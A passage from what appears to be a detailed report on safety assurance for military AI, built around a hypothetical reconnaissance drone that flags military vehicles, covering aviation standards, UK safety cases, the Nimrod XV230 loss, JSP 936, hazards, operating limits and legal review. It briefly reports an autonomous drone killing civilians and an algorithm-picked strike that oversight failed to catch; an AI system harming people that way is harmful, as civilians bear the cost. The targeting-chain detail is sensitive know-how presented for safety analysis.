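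EASA replaces the missing trail with "learning assurance", in which developers trace the intended function to the conditions of use, then to the data they need, and then to the model's measured performance. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. Learning assurance gives reviewers less to check than they had before. For example, they can confirm that the training set contained lorries at dusk, but not that the model learned a sound way of telling lorries from missile launchers. The Ministry of Defence's AI directive acknowledges the same loss of traceability, which affects how projects write their requirements.

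### Aviation standards for machine learning

None of the main aviation standards for machine learning was in force in early December 2026. The technical standard furthest along is ARP6983, developed jointly by SAE, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. Their committee began work in 2019 and first produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. The draft standard then drew about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025. The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

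The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that developers freeze before use, so that they do not keep learning in service. It will not apply to any component that needs a level above C. It also excludes human factors and information security, on which the committee is preparing separate reports. A second issue is to cover more techniques, and EUROCAE expects a report in mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

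EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to each part of aviation, such as aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes.

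EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention in real time. The proposed rules apply to levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-regulation blog post, the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning but exclude systems that learn in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

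EASA also publishes a concept paper as guidance, without legal force. Its second issue, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic). The comment period closed in August.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a work plan and creates no requirements. It does not exclude any kind of learning, but it distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in operation and need a different kind of assurance. An American manufacturer that wants to use a trained model in an aircraft still has to agree with the FAA, case by case, on how to show that the model is safe.

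None of this would bind a British military drone, because Britain has left EASA and both the European Union's aviation law and its AI Act exclude military uses. A developer could still follow the civil standards voluntarily and cite them as good practice, but they would support only part of the safety argument. Software whose wrong flag could lead to a fatal strike would probably need level A or B, which is above the limit of the first issue of ED-324. Aircraft designers can sometimes justify a lower level if a second, independent component would also have to fail. On the drone, the second safeguard is the operator, but a person cannot be assigned a software level, and the draft standard does not cover human factors.

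### The UK Air System Safety Case

The Ministry of Defence both creates and regulates the risk of military flying, so it keeps its aviation regulator outside the commands that buy and fly aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* requires an Air System Safety Case for every aircraft that is on the UK Military Aircraft Register or due to join it. The regulation exempts drones in the lowest-risk categories, which depend mainly on a drone's weight and on how and where it flies. A light reconnaissance drone could be exempt even if its recognition model endangered a whole town. This section assumes that the drone is heavy enough to need a safety case.

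The top claim is that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. The first part is mostly an argument about the aircraft's design and condition. For the drone, the model's 2% error rate (G4) belongs to the first part, and the operators' ability to reject wrong flags (G5) belongs to the second.

A safety case has one owner at a time. While the Ministry is buying the aircraft, this is the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the whole programme. Before service flying puts anyone's life at risk, ownership passes to an operating duty holder in the force that will fly the aircraft, or to an accountable manager if a contractor will fly it. Flight testing has a separate safety case with its own owner.

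| Stage | Version of the safety case | Owner | What it must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline business case | Strategy | Senior responsible owner | The force could manage the aircraft safely throughout its life |
| Full business case | Acquisition basis | Senior responsible owner | The project knows its safety requirements and how to prove them, and risk has influenced the choice of design |
| Test flying | Live (development) | Duty holder for the test flying | The test flying itself is acceptably safe |
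| Entry into service | Live (in-service) | Duty holder in the force that will fly it | The aircraft is safe to operate, and people are operating it safely, in a stated context |

The first two versions correspond to the concept and assessment phases of the UK acquisition cycle. Development flying usually takes place during demonstration and manufacture. The duty holder then keeps the in-service version up to date through to disposal. At each business case, the future user must endorse the report, and the regulator gives its own statement to the committee that approves the spending. The regulator also reviews a full report before the aircraft goes on the register.

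The early versions can influence decisions that are hard to reverse. When the drone project submits its outline business case, the model may not exist yet. The project can still say that it intends operators to check every flag, and the future user can reply that the force will never have enough operators for that. If the user raises this objection only after the force has bought 500 drones, the force will probably have to restrict their use or accept a weaker safety case.

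Evidence from flight testing does not automatically carry over to service flying. A test team might fly the drone over a range with parked lorries, where no strike could follow if the drone flagged one wrongly. The team's safety case could rely on that fact alone, but the duty holder for service flying would need a different argument.

#### The safety statement

Once the aircraft is flying, the duty holder signs a safety statement, personally declaring that every current or foreseeable risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable in a stated context. The statement also sets out any areas of concern. The duty holder renews it at least once a year and before any significant change to the aircraft or its use. The decision to release a system for service draws on this statement.

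The duty holder also reviews the whole safety case every year, compared with every ten years for a nuclear plant. A change in operating context, an accident, a major design change or the spread of a new safety technology through the aviation industry can also prompt a review. The owner decides, in consultation with others, whether such a change needs one.

The regulation requires independent assurance before the aircraft enters service. After that, the duty holder carries out the yearly assurance, mainly through a working group they chair. Under the Military Aviation Authority's guidance, the duty holder must "strongly consider" another independent check when the context changes. A commander who moved the drone from the front line to the town would have changed the context on which G2 depends, but the duty holder would decide whether to get another independent check.

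#### The operating-context checklist

The manual includes a checklist to help authors describe how and where a force will use an aircraft. It covers whether the aircraft has a crew, how much of the flying is automatic, whether it flies by day or night, and what kind of airspace it uses. It also covers desert, sea, snow and dust, and military tasks such as low flying, weapons and air-to-air refuelling.

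An author could complete nearly all of the checklist for the drone without recording the most important fact, the share of civilian vehicles on the road below. The "Area of operation" entry comes closest, and another entry covers any other operating aspects that experts consider significant. The checklist suits hazards that arise from flying, but a recognition model also needs entries for the mix of traffic, the types of vehicle and any disguise the enemy may use.

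The safety case must explicitly address unusually risky activities, and the manual suggests a separate module for some of them. Flights over towns could have their own module, with their own operator trials, so that the good record from the front line doesn't hide a weak safety argument for flying over towns. Two forces that use the same drone in different ways would each need their own safety case, although they could share evidence.

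#### Training, doctrine and organisation

The Ministry of Defence divides any military capability into eight "lines of development": training, equipment, personnel, information, concepts and doctrine, organisation, infrastructure, and logistics. The safety case has to cover all eight. The Military Aviation Authority found that projects had paid too much attention to equipment and sometimes mistook the equipment safety assessment for the whole safety case. They also often missed the links between the lines. For example, controlling a hazard in the design may depend on a training course, and controlling a likely human error may depend on a feature of the design.

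The manual's worked example divides aircrew competence into three claims: crews are qualified or under instruction, they have kept in practice, and someone regularly assesses them. The evidence includes certified courses, logbooks and supervisors' checks of those logbooks. The manual warns that total flying hours can mislead, because crews may fly many routine hours without using a particular skill. A drone operator at the front line might log 500 hours but reject only a handful of wrong flags. To show that this operator was ready for the town, the force would need simulator sessions in which most flags were wrong.

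The safety argument also depends on doctrine and organisation. If new doctrine let operators send flagged positions straight to an artillery unit, there would be fewer chances to catch a mistake, and G2 would need a new argument even though the drone was unchanged. A reorganisation that gave each operator four drones to watch would weaken G5. A well-structured safety case lets the duty holder find the claims that depend on a unit or procedure before anyone changes it.

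### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod MR2 reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in the air, killing all 14 people on board. It was the largest loss of life for British forces in a single incident since the Falklands War.

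Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, through a valve meant to release it, and run back along the outside of the fuselage. It then seeped in through joints further back and reached a pipe that carried hot air from the engines. There was at least an even chance that nothing on the aircraft had failed. The valve and the pipe had worked as designed, and Haddon-Cave found no fault with the crew or that aircraft's maintenance.

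The danger had built up over decades. The pipe was part of the original aircraft. Engineers later added air-conditioning equipment that kept the pipe hot during flight, and then permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, which made an overflow more likely. Each of the three had a sensible purpose, but nobody recognised the danger they created together.

The safety case was the best chance to notice. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft, and the Nimrod's was finished by 2005. BAE Systems wrote most of it for the project team that managed the aircraft in the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The authors did consider a fire in the compartment where this one began. The Military Aviation Authority sets out how they came to dismiss it:

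- They credited the compartment with a system to detect and put out fires. It had neither.
- They stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. Crews used it throughout flight.
- They relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The fleet had had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 it had about one a fortnight.
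- They missed the overflow valve just ahead of the compartment, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape there and get back inside.

A Nimrod pilot could probably have corrected the claim about the pipe at once, and a mechanic the claim about leaks, but pilots and mechanics were not involved enough. BAE Systems' reports also left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

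Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed above all the belief, shared by every organisation involved, that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be "safe anyway". The people writing the safety case thought they were recording something they already knew. In his account, BAE Systems hid from its customer how much work remained, the project team delegated the task without proper oversight, and QinetiQ supported the result without reading the reports. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation in the Ministry of Defence that had shifted attention from airworthiness to budgets.

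His recommendations led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He also wanted named individuals to answer for the safety of aircraft, as duty holders now do. These changes would make it harder to repeat the Nimrod's paperwork errors, but good results can also lead people to believe that a system is safe anyway. After a few months at the front line, where the drone's flags are nearly always right, operators and commanders might regard the model as proven and still trust it in the town, where most flags are wrong.

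### The case against safety cases

The Nimrod safety case was unusually bad, but some critics think its faults come from the method itself. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence against it. Haddon-Cave similarly found that people tended to use safety cases to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been examining what might make it unsafe.

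Paperwork is the other main complaint. Haddon-Cave described safety cases that consultants had padded to justify their invoices, and that gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. Auditors tended to check that the procedure had been followed without asking whether the argument was any good. Tim Kelly, whose three-stage sequence the British military adopted, listed similar "traps" in 2008. A project can claim in a diagram that it has dealt with every hazard and cite its hazard log as proof, when the entries in the log are less clear-cut. Readers can also mistake an impressive diagram for a sound argument.

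Defenders of the method usually reply that safety cases need independent challenge. The military regulator wants reviewers who are competent and free of commercial, peer and rank pressure. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. Kelly pointed out that criticising a safety case takes a different skill from writing one. For a trained model, a reviewer needs to understand both machine learning and military flying, and few people are likely to know both. A reviewer from the drone's manufacturer might spot a weakness in the test set that an independent aviation expert would miss, but would have less reason to report it.

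Another reply to Leveson is to require people to search for counter-evidence. The 2021 edition of the Goal Structuring Notation standard includes a way to draw a challenge to a claim, so that an objection stays in the diagram until someone answers it. The Ministry of Defence also expects contractors to look for evidence against their claims. This reply is more direct because it makes someone responsible for doubting the claims. It works best when the task is narrow enough to succeed or fail, such as finding ten kinds of civilian vehicle that the drone's model usually flags as military. A team asked whether the model is safe will probably give an opinion instead. The search can still miss problems the team doesn't think to test for, so finding nothing is only moderate evidence of safety.

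Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The name did not catch on, but the current regulation reflects some of his advice. Under it, the safety case report should be a single document that states the argument clearly, summarises the evidence and shows where to find the rest.

A duty holder is more likely to read a 20-page safety case than a 2,000-page one, and more likely to notice if it contains a false statement about a fire extinguisher. Shortening a safety case can also hide problems behind a broad claim such as "all hazards mitigated". The drone's report could state G5 in one line, but the duty holder would still need a quick way to find out which wrong flags the operators in the trials had accepted.

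## Setting requirements: intended use, hazards and operating limits

The team on a military AI project makes its first safety decisions before there is a model to test. At the requirements stage, it writes down the system's intended use, hazards, safety requirements and operating limits. The intended use determines which hazards can arise, each hazard leads to requirements that reduce it, and the operating limits state the conditions in which the team expects to meet those requirements. If any of these changes, the team has to review the others.

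For the drone, "flag military vehicles" would be too short a statement of intended use, because it leaves out who acts on a flag. A better one might read:

> The system flags possible military vehicles in live daytime video from an unarmed drone flying over open country that most civilians have left. A trained operator examines every flag before anyone acts on it. Nobody may treat a flag as an identification, or the absence of flags as proof that a road is clear.

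The last sentence rules out a use that the engineers might never have considered. The model misses one military vehicle in twenty, so a patrol commander who assumed that unflagged roads were clear would eventually encounter a vehicle it had missed.

### JSP 936, the British directive on AI

British projects work under Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. It applies as soon as a project considers using AI, and its first example of a system in scope is software that recognises objects in reconnaissance images. There is no list of permitted and forbidden systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a project builds and uses a system, whatever the system does.

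The directive doesn't prescribe one lifecycle, but it attaches requirements to each stage of development. These are some of the compulsory ones:

| Stage | What the project must do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Plan how to meet the ministry's ethical principles throughout the system's life |
| Requirements | Analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and describe the operating context |
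| Architecture | Trace the design to the requirements and protect against the failures found in the hazard analysis |
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate, and record where all of it came from |
| Model development | Supply the model with a record of its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses |
| Verification and validation | Test across the operating limits and at their edges, and demonstrate safe behaviour beyond them |
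| Use and modification | Monitor both the environment and the model's performance |

The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it appeared in November 2024. A project team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is reasonable in a young field, but it makes the directive a weak basis for a hold point. A defence project can continue with such a plan in place, whereas the nuclear regulator expects an adequate safety case before a stage begins.

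Some of the supporting material is now in place. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) reports that each part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as broadly following the AI lifecycle. *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, lists an ethical risk toolkit that forms part 2 of the directive but is not public, so outsiders can't judge all of the guidance.

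#### Requirements for behaviour that nobody wrote

Engineers can trace conventional software from its requirements to its code and back. The directive acknowledges that in machine learning this link is often lost, in both directions, at the step where developers would specify how the software should work. That makes it difficult to be sure that the software meets the requirements allocated to it.

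Instead, the project must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. For example, the drone's team can't write steps for the model to recognise a gun under a camouflage net, but it can require several thousand training images of such guns, taken from the heights at which the drone will fly and at every sun angle that the operating limits allow. A reviewer can count the images and check the angles, but testing must still determine whether the model learned to recognise the gun or only the net.

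The ministry accepts that this raises the risk and wants a recorded argument for choosing AI over other methods wherever the risk is major. It adds that projects must not adopt AI in some applications, because imprecise requirements, lost traceability and unpredictable behaviour will present too much risk. The directive sets no threshold for "too much", so two teams with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions.

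In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identify eight areas where the JSP 936 directive is hard to apply. According to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance, but that projects need better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. They worked from a structured reading of the directive's requirements, which can identify requirements that are hard to meet but can't measure how often real projects fail to meet them.

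The first of those areas affects the drone directly. The directive requires the team to demonstrate performance with confidence that matches the risk, but leaves it to decide how many test images, from how many places, are enough to support a claimed 2% error rate.

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Britain has no separate route for buying AI, so AI purchases inherit assumptions designed for hardware. A buyer of trucks can fix the requirements in a contract and check each truck against them on delivery. But the drone's team will probably learn from the first trials that some of its requirements were wrong, so it needs a contract that lets it change them.

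### Hazards from the model, the operator and the orders

A conventional hazard analysis starts with parts that break. The drone's most dangerous failures can occur with every part in working order, so its team needs a method that covers the exchange between the model and the people who use it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose one. ("Left shifting" means moving work earlier in the schedule.)

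Analysts first draw a diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine, and mark every point where information crosses between them. At each crossing they ask six questions about the machine's output:

- How often is it acceptable?
- Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
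- How does the system handle and report uncertainty?
- Does performance fall off gently near the edge of the operating limits?

Analysts ask whether the person is using the system's output as the designer intended. They then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The worked example is a fictional airport where software recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A recommendation is useless if the controller can't understand it in time. After several such failures, the controller may ignore the software altogether, which Larwood and colleagues call "disuse", or follow its advice without understanding it, which they call "misuse". Both can result from the same fault in the machine.

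Their diagram has lanes for the operator and the machine. The drone's needs another for the commander, because some hazards begin with an order. A first list for the drone might look like this, with invented figures:

| Hazard | Source | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The model flags a civilian vehicle | Model | The 2% limit applies to each common type of civilian vehicle as well as to the average |
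| H2. The model misses a military vehicle | Model | Patrols keep another means of warning, and the screen never marks a road as clear |
| H3. A flag flickers on and off as a vehicle turns | Model | A flag stays on the screen for five seconds after the last detection |
| H4. An operator accepts a flag without examining it | Operator | No operator receives more than 30 flags an hour |
| H5. An operator starts to ignore flags | Operator | A supervisor reviews a sample of rejected flags each day |
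| H6. A commander orders a strike on a flag that nobody has checked | Orders | The system sends no position to an artillery unit until an operator has confirmed the flag |
| H7. A unit fires at a position after the vehicle has left | Orders | A position expires after two minutes unless an operator confirms it again |

The requirement for H1 is stricter than it looks. Suppose one civilian vehicle in a hundred is a horsebox, and the model flags every horsebox but only 1% of other civilian vehicles. It would wrongly flag about 2% of civilian vehicles overall, so it would meet G4, the safety case's claim about wrong flags, while putting every horsebox driver in danger.

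The limit for H4 is based on the operator's time, assuming that examining a flag takes 90 seconds and that the drone sees 1,000 vehicles in a ten-hour day. At the front line, where half the vehicles are military, the model raises 485 flags, or about 48 an hour, which would take 73 minutes of every hour to examine. In the town behind the lines, it raises about three an hour. The operator therefore has the least time to check flags at the front line, where they are nearly always right and a habit of accepting them would do little visible harm. A limit of 30 flags an hour per operator means the force needs two operators there, a staffing requirement that no software change can meet.

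Hazards that come from orders are the hardest for the manufacturer to control. Software can block the release of an unconfirmed position, but it can't stop a commander from telling operators to confirm every flag within five seconds. The directive requires a project to pass new hazards up to whoever manages the safety of the wider system. It also notes that a project may have to assess how the AI affects the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom a force may use weapons in a particular operation. The requirement for H6 should appear in those orders as well as in the code.

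Recent wars may include cases of each kind. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a US strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight failed to catch the error. If those reports are right, the closest entries in the table are H7 and H4, and a more accurate model might have made no difference. Cole and Wilkinson also report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. H4 and H5 do not apply to such a system because no operator accepts or rejects targets, so an error like H1 leads directly to deaths.

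### Writing operating limits for combat

The safety case for the drone first gave its context of use as daylight, open country and the drone's own camera. To turn these terms into operating limits, the team has to give each one a value and say how a crew would know that the drone had gone outside the limit.

| Term | Limit | How the crew would know |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Clock and map position |
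| Height | 300–600 metres above the ground | Altimeter and terrain map |
| Sensor | The drone's own camera, with no changes | Equipment record and check before launch |
| Area | Inside a boundary drawn around open country | Satellite navigation |
| Traffic | At least 30% of vehicles are military | Rough estimate from the flags |
| Enemy deception | The enemy is not disguising vehicles or setting out decoys | Intelligence reports, if any |
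| Civilian behaviour | Civilians are not travelling in convoys or driving old army lorries | No reliable way |

The first four terms suit the method well. The directive requires measures to keep a system within bounds and suggests limits of place, time or function, all of which the drone's software could enforce by itself. The team can also add a margin, as Larwood and colleagues suggest, for instance by testing the model from 200 to 700 metres and approving it from 300 to 600. Even these limits depend on instruments that an enemy can attack. A drone whose satellite navigation is jammed may not detect that it has crossed the boundary.

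Traffic is a borderline case. No instrument measures the share of military vehicles on a road, but the model's own output gives a clue. If *p* is that share and the error rates are as stated, the model flags a fraction

*f* = 0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

of all the vehicles it sees, so the crew can estimate *p* as (*f* − 0.02) / 0.93. At the 30% limit, the model flags about 30 vehicles in every 100, and about one flag in twenty is wrong. If the model starts to flag fewer vehicles than that, the crew has reason to think the traffic has become too civilian.

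The estimate fails when the crew needs it most. Suppose the true military share falls to 25%, which is outside the limit, and unfamiliar vehicles push the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 10%. The model now flags 31 vehicles in 100. Because the formula still uses the 2% rate, it counts the extra errors as military vehicles and gives a military share of 31%. The drone therefore appears to be within its limits, even though about one flag in four is wrong.

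Operators who check carefully would notice that they were rejecting many more flags than before. Their rejections are a better signal than the formula, but using them makes the argument circular. The safety case relies on the limits to show that operators can do their job, and then relies on operators to show that the drone is within its limits. An occasional independent check of recorded video would avoid this circularity, but with a delay of several hours.

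Nobody can measure the last two terms in flight, and successful deception goes unreported. Civilians who have seen drones bring strikes may also start driving in groups or covering their loads with tarpaulins, which could make their vehicles look more military from above. The directive recommends that risk analyses include the reasonably predictable behaviour of others, friendly and hostile, but a crew that expects decoys still cannot know whether any are on the road that day.

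It would be more honest to record these two terms as assumptions than as limits. Someone should be responsible for each assumption and know what would overturn it. For the drone, one confirmed report of soldiers moving in civilian lorries might be enough to suspend strike requests based on flags until the duty holder reviews the safety case. This control is slower than an altimeter and depends on an intelligence officer knowing that the safety case exists.

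The same applies when the ministry buys an autonomous system from the civil market. The project must identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for, which the directive calls the "military delta", and test whether the differences reduce performance. For a model designed to count cars on motorways, the delta might include smoke, damaged vehicles, camouflage and an enemy trying to make it fail.

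A drone's model takes only one kind of input, pictures, but a software agent that carries out multi-step tasks for a headquarters may read many kinds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says such agents challenge several assumptions, including that inputs can be specified and that the range of behaviour is bounded. It proposes a bounded "mission envelope" instead, which resembles operating limits in principle. A team would have to define the envelope by what the agent is allowed to do, because it can't list everything the agent might read.

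Validating operating limits is an unsolved problem outside defence as well. Larwood and colleagues call it "very challenging and an open research question", and warn that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached those limits.

### Why legal terms resist testing

Requirements that restate the law of armed conflict, such as "The system shall identify only combatants" or "The system shall recommend only proportionate strikes", are hard to test. The team would need a set of examples with agreed right answers, and many examples would have no agreed answer.

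Whether someone is a combatant depends mainly on membership of a party's armed forces, which a camera can't detect. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a person can lose and regain protection within an afternoon without looking any different. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. In case of doubt, a person must be presumed to be a civilian, but the law doesn't define how much doubt triggers this presumption. An engineer who sets a model to report a combatant at 90% confidence is therefore making a legal judgment about how much doubt is acceptable, perhaps without realizing it.

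Vehicles raise the same difficulty. The drone's model detects military vehicles, but the law permits attacks on military objectives, a category that depends on an object's nature, location, purpose or use and on the advantage of destroying it at the time. Even a model that recognised every military vehicle without error would flag an army ambulance, which the law protects, and miss a farmer's pickup full of mortar shells, which may be a lawful target.

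"Proportionate" is harder still to specify. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help assess the harm by estimating how many people are within range of a blast, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a radio truck may give a large advantage an hour before an assault and very little the next day. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and reasonable commanders can disagree about how to weigh them. If a team trained a model on a thousand past strikes that officers had labelled as proportionate or not, the model would learn to imitate those officers.

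Government policies on human control use similar terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that a US directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy rests on meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", but neither phrase specifies what testers should measure.

Some legal duties do translate into engineering requirements. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, treats human control over force as both a legal and a design constraint. Operators must be able to intervene, override or abort in time to affect the outcome. The paper attributes this requirement to humanitarian law, although the treaties don't contain the phrase "meaningful human control". For the drone, the team could require that an operator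 be able to withdraw a strike request within three seconds at any time before the weapon is released, which can be tested with a stopwatch.

Civilian engineers struggle with legal terms too. In *From Obligation to Specification*, a 2026 survey on turning the European Union's AI Act into software requirements, practitioners said they were unsure what the Act's obligations mean and lacked systematic tools for mapping them to checks. Regulators and courts can settle these questions for civilian engineers over time, but a targeting team may get its answer only from an investigation after a strike.

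The judgements each legal term requires should be divided between the machine and a named person. The drone's model can look for a gun turret or a missile tube, which testers can label consistently. The operator then looks for a red cross, a white flag or people climbing out, and the commander judges proportionality. The safety case should state who makes each judgement and what information they have, so nobody takes the model's accuracy as evidence that a strike was lawful.

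### What an Article 36 review can add

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain but not the United States, which conducts its own legal reviews and requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons.

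The safety case covers unintended harm, and a legal review can assess whether the intended harm is lawful. The review can start early, because the duty to conduct one begins when a state studies a weapon. Lawyers who read the drone's statement of intended use at that point might object to "open country that most civilians have left" and ask who will confirm that they have gone. If the lawyers approve a system only on conditions, such as no use over towns, the team can write those conditions into the operating limits.

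The review can't supply the missing numbers, because lawyers can find a weapon capable of distinguishing soldiers from civilians without specifying how often it may fail, and they depend on the same test reports as the engineers. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so their approval doesn't make any particular attack lawful, and the commander must still judge that at the time. States also review their own weapons and have no general duty to publish the results, so a review is weak evidence for anyone outside the government.

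The drone may not need a legal review, because the treaty doesn't define "means or method of warfare" and a lawyer could argue that an unarmed aircraft with image software is neither. The same model in a loitering munition would plainly be part of a weapon. A review is worth having in both cases, because the model influences which vehicles a force attacks. JSP 936 makes the question less important by requiring legal advice at the start of every AI project, and at later stages where relevant, whether or not the system counts as a weapon.

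### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car can usually pull over when it meets conditions it can't handle. Engineers call this a safe state, and many civilian machines are designed to reach one whenever something goes wrong. Sofia and colleagues point out that in defence, inaction can be a mission failure. If a ship's defensive gun shuts down because an incoming missile produces an unfamiliar radar signal, the gun can't protect the crew from that missile. If a loitering munition breaks off its dive, it still has to come down with a live warhead.

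Stopping can be dangerous for both civilian and military systems, though the degree of danger differs. A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and an airliner can't stop in the air, so aircraft designers duplicate vital systems to keep it flying. In combat, however, an enemy may be waiting for the system to stop, and may make smoke if poor visibility triggers a shutdown.

The drone can fly home when something goes wrong, although the troops below then lose their lookout. It is less obvious what the model should do. Suppose cloud builds up and the light falls below the limit. The software could hide all flags, which would protect civilian drivers from being wrongly flagged but leave a patrol without warning. It could keep showing flags with a caution on the screen, but operators would probably learn to ignore the caution. Or it could send plain video, if the force has enough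 people to watch it.

A better requirement would separate the two uses of a flag. Outside the operating limits, the system could block strike requests based on flags but still warn nearby troops. A wrong warning makes a patrol take cover for no reason, which is much less serious than a wrong strike. Nervous soldiers may still fire at a lorry they have been warned about, so the warning would have to be marked as unconfirmed. This gives the drone a partly safe state, which the team can find only by asking who uses the output and for what.

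The directive lets each project choose whether its system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning that it keeps working after a fault. The team must consider that choice carefully and define how the system will respond to foreseeable conditions outside its design. Sofia and colleagues go further and call for systems that adjust their risk thresholds while running and move between modes before, during and after a mission. Changing modes is sensible, because a drone on the ground can stay there, but changing the threshold for acceptable risk in flight is more troubling. In Britain the duty holder makes that decision, and software that relaxes the threshold would be making it on the duty holder's behalf. The duty holder could instead approve a short list of modes in advance, with the conditions for entering each one.

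### A lifecycle from systems engineering

Engineers, lawyers, trainers and commanders all contribute at this stage, and a project needs a way to make sure each does so in time. In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) argue that systems engineering, the established discipline of managing a complex system over its whole life, already offers a process for this, so the military doesn't need to invent one. Zena Assaad is an engineer at the Australian National University, and Adam Hepworth directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems. They wrote the paper for an international commission set up by the Dutch government.

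Assaad and Hepworth simplify a framework from the engineering body IEEE, reducing nine lifecycle stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. At every stage, the project team evaluates legal, regulatory and policy requirements, considers the training and integration of the people involved, and updates its risk assessment. Someone has to take documented responsibility for each task, because they define responsible AI as AI whose development and use people can trace and account for.

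The use case is a fictional command-and-control system that connects drones, ground vehicles and crewed platforms. It finds possible threats, checks them with other machines and human teammates, and proposes actions to a commander. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action. During planning, the team defines what the system may do and the commander's role. During design, they examine each platform separately, because laws for aircraft and for ground vehicles may conflict. During development, they test both the platforms and the whole network, since a platform that works alone may fail once it is connected. Deployment includes new risk assessments for each operating environment.

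The example is useful for exposing tasks that no single specialist covers. An aviation lawyer and a vehicle lawyer could each approve their own platform without noticing a conflict between the two platforms, whereas a project that followed the method would have someone responsible for checking. Assaad and Hepworth say the use case demonstrates the model's effectiveness, but it does not involve a real project or compare the outcome with that of another method. Their tables list what a team should assess at each stage but do not work through a particular hazard or set a limit.

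Two of their choices would cause problems for the drone. They leave ethics out of scope as too broad and subjective, whereas JSP 936 requires a project to identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and targets, and to assess the effect on each group. They also leave detailed assessment of specific operating environments until the deployment stage. By then, the developers would have chosen training images for the front line, and the force would have trained its operators for it. Under JSP 936, the software requirements must cover the operating context, including the make-up of the training and test data, so a team that followed it would have to decide at the outset how many of the vehicles in its images should be civilian.

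## Evidence from training data and bought-in models

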